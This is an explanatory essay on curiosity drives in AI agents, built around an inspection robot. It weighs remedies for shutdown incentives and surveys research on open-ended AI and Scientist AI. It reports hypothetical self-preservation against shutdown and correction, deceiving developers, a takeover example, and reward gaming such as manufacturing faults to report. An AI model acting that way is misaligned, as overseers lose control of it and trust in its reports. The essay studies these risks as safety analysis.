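The example assumes that the robot plans ahead, understands what the switch does and chooses whatever earns the most reward. An agent that plays Atari games with a novelty bonus usually has no information about its switch. Some active agents also don't resist stopping, such as the copies of Claude that ended their own conversations.

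Many goals besides novelty can give an agent a reason to stay switched on, as discussed under empowerment. In *The technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2026), who studies the safety of AI designed to work like the brain, gives the example of an AI that is trying to cure cancer. A novelty reward adds to this problem because it still gives the AI a reason to stay on after it has finished its task.

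The table compares three remedies. The last column shows how many points the robot would give up to avoid a shutdown it knew was coming.

| Remedy | Value of continuing | Value of shutdown | Most it would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Satiation: the reward halves with each step of exploring | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Time limit: rewards count for only three more steps | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
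| Indifference: shutdown pays whatever continuing would have earned | 20 | 20 | 0 |

With satiation, a 1-point penalty for touching the switch would be enough to deter the robot, but the same penalty would do little if the robot had 20 points to gain. Satiation also seems realistic for some kinds of curiosity. As Cohen and colleagues note, an agent that starts with finite uncertainty can gain only a finite amount of information. If the robot began with 100 bits of uncertainty and earned 0.2 points per bit, its expected lifetime curiosity reward would be at most 20 points.

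A drive to explore that returns when the surroundings change would suit the inspection robot, but it would also bring back the reason to avoid shutdown. A robot that could gain more by seeing new places would also have a reason to leave the site once it had nothing new to see there.

A time limit works if it applies to the rewards that the robot considers when it plans. If only three steps count, the robot has no reason to spend five tampering with the switch. If the limit is just a timer that cuts the power, the robot has as much reason to tamper with the timer as with the switch.

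Byrnes traces the reluctance to shut down mainly to preferences about the distant future, where effort spent on staying active has time to produce results. A limit that restarts every night would remove most of that incentive, but also the reward for learning something tonight that becomes useful only next month. Byrnes doubts that giving up long-term preferences altogether would help, because an AI without them wouldn't achieve much and a less cautious company would soon build one that did.

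Indifference keeps the drive at full strength without giving the robot a reason to disable the switch, since it gets 20 points whether or not it is shut down and would lose 1 by disabling the switch. However, the robot also has no reason to keep the switch working. If the switch breaks and takes one step to repair, the robot would lose 0.2 points by fixing it, so it leaves it broken. It has no reason to prepare for shutdown either, and might take a pump apart just before its owner turns the robot off. The compensation for shutdown also has to match what the robot expects to earn by continuing. If shutdown gives 25 points when the robot expects only 20 from continuing, it gains 5 by provoking someone into pressing the switch.

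None of the three completely solves the problem, but satiation and a time limit make it smaller, so a modest penalty or a well-protected switch may be enough. They are also fairly easy to combine with the time budget described in the previous section.

### Curiosity and human aims

Byrnes discusses curiosity in AI with a brain-like design, where one part learns and another, written by programmers, supplies rewards much as innate drives do in animals. He thinks such an AI may need a curiosity drive to become highly capable. The programmers would include the drive to make the AI more capable, but satisfying its curiosity would then be a goal in itself for the AI.

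He gives the deliberately extreme example of an AI so curious about patterns in the digits of π that it wipes out humanity and covers the Earth with supercomputers to calculate more of them. Whether π would have this effect depends on the reward. An AI rewarded for learning progress might soon lose interest, because nobody has found a pattern in the digits that would let it keep improving. But the argument only requires that some subject keeps producing reward and that the AI values this reward more than human welfare.

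In the more ordinary storeroom example, the owner can notice the unread gauges and lower the weight on curiosity. Byrnes calls this the usual debugging loop, in which developers train an agent, see what it does, change the reward and try again. He expects this loop to fail once an AI can anticipate the correction, because hiding the problem would help the AI keep pursuing its goal.

Byrnes suggests turning the curiosity drive off once the AI is intelligent enough, because it should then be able to seek information to help with its other goals. He expects the change to improve its abilities, presumably because it would no longer spend time on irrelevant questions. His suggestion fits the results on exploration without a separate reward, where agents with better memory and planning had less need for one.

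Deciding when to remove the drive is difficult. If developers remove it too early, the AI may not have learned enough to explore well without it. If they wait too long, the AI may be able to resist the change. Byrnes says they might have to find the right moment by trial and error, but he has no good answer for how to do that safely with an AI that may be trying to deceive them.

Byrnes's argument doesn't carry over directly to today's language models. He thinks they get most of their abilities from imitating human text and that this makes them more likely to follow instructions in a common-sense way. He expects AI that learns mainly from rewards to behave quite differently. People who expect future systems to keep resembling language models therefore have less reason to worry about this danger, unless developers add a strong curiosity reward in later training.

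An AI's curiosity about humans would protect them only if the AI also cared about their welfare. Some people hope that curiosity would make an AI safer, because it would find humans interesting and want to keep them around. *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* replies that keeping humans around isn't the most efficient way to satisfy a curiosity drive, which seems right for a general drive. A biologist may be fascinated by mice and still dissect them. Even an AI that was interested only in people might learn more by experimenting on them than by leaving them alone.

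### Creating things to discover

A drive to explore may not even prevent stagnation if the agent finds a state with a high enough reward. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, applies the dark-room problem to reward in general. An agent that finds a highly rewarding state, in its surroundings or in itself, will try to stay there, and that state becomes its dark room. Chen's example is a laundry robot rewarded for cleaning dirty clothes, which deliberately soils clean ones so it can wash them again.

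The laundry robot's version of the dark room is a routine that keeps earning reward, so its stagnation takes the form of repetition rather than idleness. A curiosity reward could lead to something similar. An inspection robot rewarded for discovering faults might loosen a few bolts overnight and then report the leak in the morning. If it were rewarded for learning progress instead, it would have to find a new kind of fault each time, but it could still cause the faults itself.

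Chen uses the example to argue against defining intelligence as the ability to maximise reward, and doesn't test how often agents behave this way. The general claim is also too strong for rewards that run out, such as rewards for gaining information, unless the agent can keep producing something new. Designers should therefore pay attention to what the agent can alter. A robot that can listen to pumps but not touch them can't create faults for itself to find.

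### Discoveries that nobody can predict

An agent built to find new things may be hard to test in advance, even if it stays within its instructions. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) ask whether people can predictably control the creativity of systems that, like evolution, keep innovating.

*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) argues that a system whose purpose is to produce new things is inherently unpredictable, so nobody can say today whether what it makes next year will be safe. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward stays the same, so people can at least expect the agent to favour behaviour that earns a lot of it. According to the paper, an open-ended system has no such stable objective.

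Behaviour is harder to predict under a curiosity reward than under a simple, fixed one, but the difference is smaller than it sounds. Byrnes mentions an AI that learned to survive forever in Tetris by pausing the game, which its programmers didn't expect even though its reward was fixed and simple. A curiosity reward can also have a fixed formula, but the behaviour it favours changes with what the agent already knows. An inspection robot might earn points for listening to pumps in its first month and for examining locked cabinets in its twelfth, so a safety test in the first month would reveal little about its behaviour in the twelfth.

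The paper also describes an agent that kept pursuing its task after losing information it needed to act safely, while its user could not stop it remotely. This case is a good reason to have a reliable off switch. It is weaker evidence against open-ended systems in particular, because the agent had an ordinary task.

Hughes and colleagues consider open-endedness essential for superhuman AI but agree that it brings risks, especially when a system acts on its surroundings straight away. If the system only proposes ideas, people can examine them first. Hughes and colleagues suggest adapting methods that limit dangerous exploration or penalise an agent for having large effects on its surroundings. Penalising large effects could work well for a robot that should observe its surroundings without changing them, but it would be harder to use in a laboratory, where an experiment may be meant to have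 a large effect.

People can contain an agent's exploration without predicting what it will discover. Cloos and colleagues argue that agents need playgrounds built for safe exploration, such as their simulated island, with extra monitoring and a record of everything the agents do. Their early runs showed that such a playground also needs secure boundaries. They warn that developing play alone could weaken an agent's tendency to follow instructions, and they don't think a car on the road or a robot in a factory should improvise.

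Cohen and colleagues make a similar comparison with parents, who try to arrange a child's surroundings so that the child may break an arm but not a neck. The child is meant to learn enough from this to recognise which unknown things are too dangerous to try later. Whether this works for an AI depends on how closely its training environment resembles the place where it will work. A robot that learns in a simulation that valves are harmless may be more dangerous in a real pumping station than one that has never touched a valve.

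### Leaving the drive out

People want many machines to wait until they are needed. The controller of a hospital's backup generator should do nothing until the power fails, which may take years. Engineers run such generators regularly to check that they still start, but a schedule is better for this than a drive to explore. An AI office assistant that has finished its work should also usually stop, instead of exploring the company's files.

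Yoshua Bengio and colleagues go further in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) and propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without having goals or acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving each answer a probability. They also suggest using such a system to judge whether an AI agent's proposed actions are too dangerous to allow.

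A system like this could sit unused for a month without a problem. It would have no novelty reward to lose at shutdown, and it would not turn any valves. People could still ask it which experiment would be most informative and then decide whether to run it. The proposal thus separates the ability to identify useful information from the drive to seek it.

People would have to supply that drive themselves, which takes time. They might also fail to ask the right question, particularly about a change nobody has noticed. And someone could turn the system into an agent by connecting its answers to a robot or a computer and letting it run. Bengio and colleagues' design reduces the danger only as long as people resist doing this.

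The opposite view is that useful AI needs such a drive. *Position Paper* (2025) argues that generally intelligent agents will need their own motivation and lifelong learning, even if they exist only to serve human needs. It adds that these features will inevitably make them capable of dangerous behaviour, and that a perfectly trustworthy agent of this kind is no more realistic than a perfectly trustworthy person.

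That is plausible for an agent with as much freedom as a person, but most deployed systems don't need that much. The harm from not adapting also depends on how fast a system's surroundings change and whether anyone else is tracking the changes. If the pumping station has ten pumps that change as often as in the earlier example, a robot that never updates its model will have outdated information about roughly 2.6 of them after a month and 8.4 after six months. An undetected fault in one pump could cause as much damage as a reckless experiment.

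The owner could avoid most of this without giving the robot any curiosity. Its ordinary rounds already take it past every pump, so an engineer could retrain it each month on the latest recordings, and its knowledge would rarely be out of date for more than three or four pumps. Retraining wouldn't help with a new pipe behind the gauges, because the rounds never go there. For that, the owner could occasionally send a person to look around, or let the robot explore for ten minutes a night without touching anything. Letting the robot explore makes the most sense at a station that people seldom visit, where a change could otherwise go unnoticed for months.
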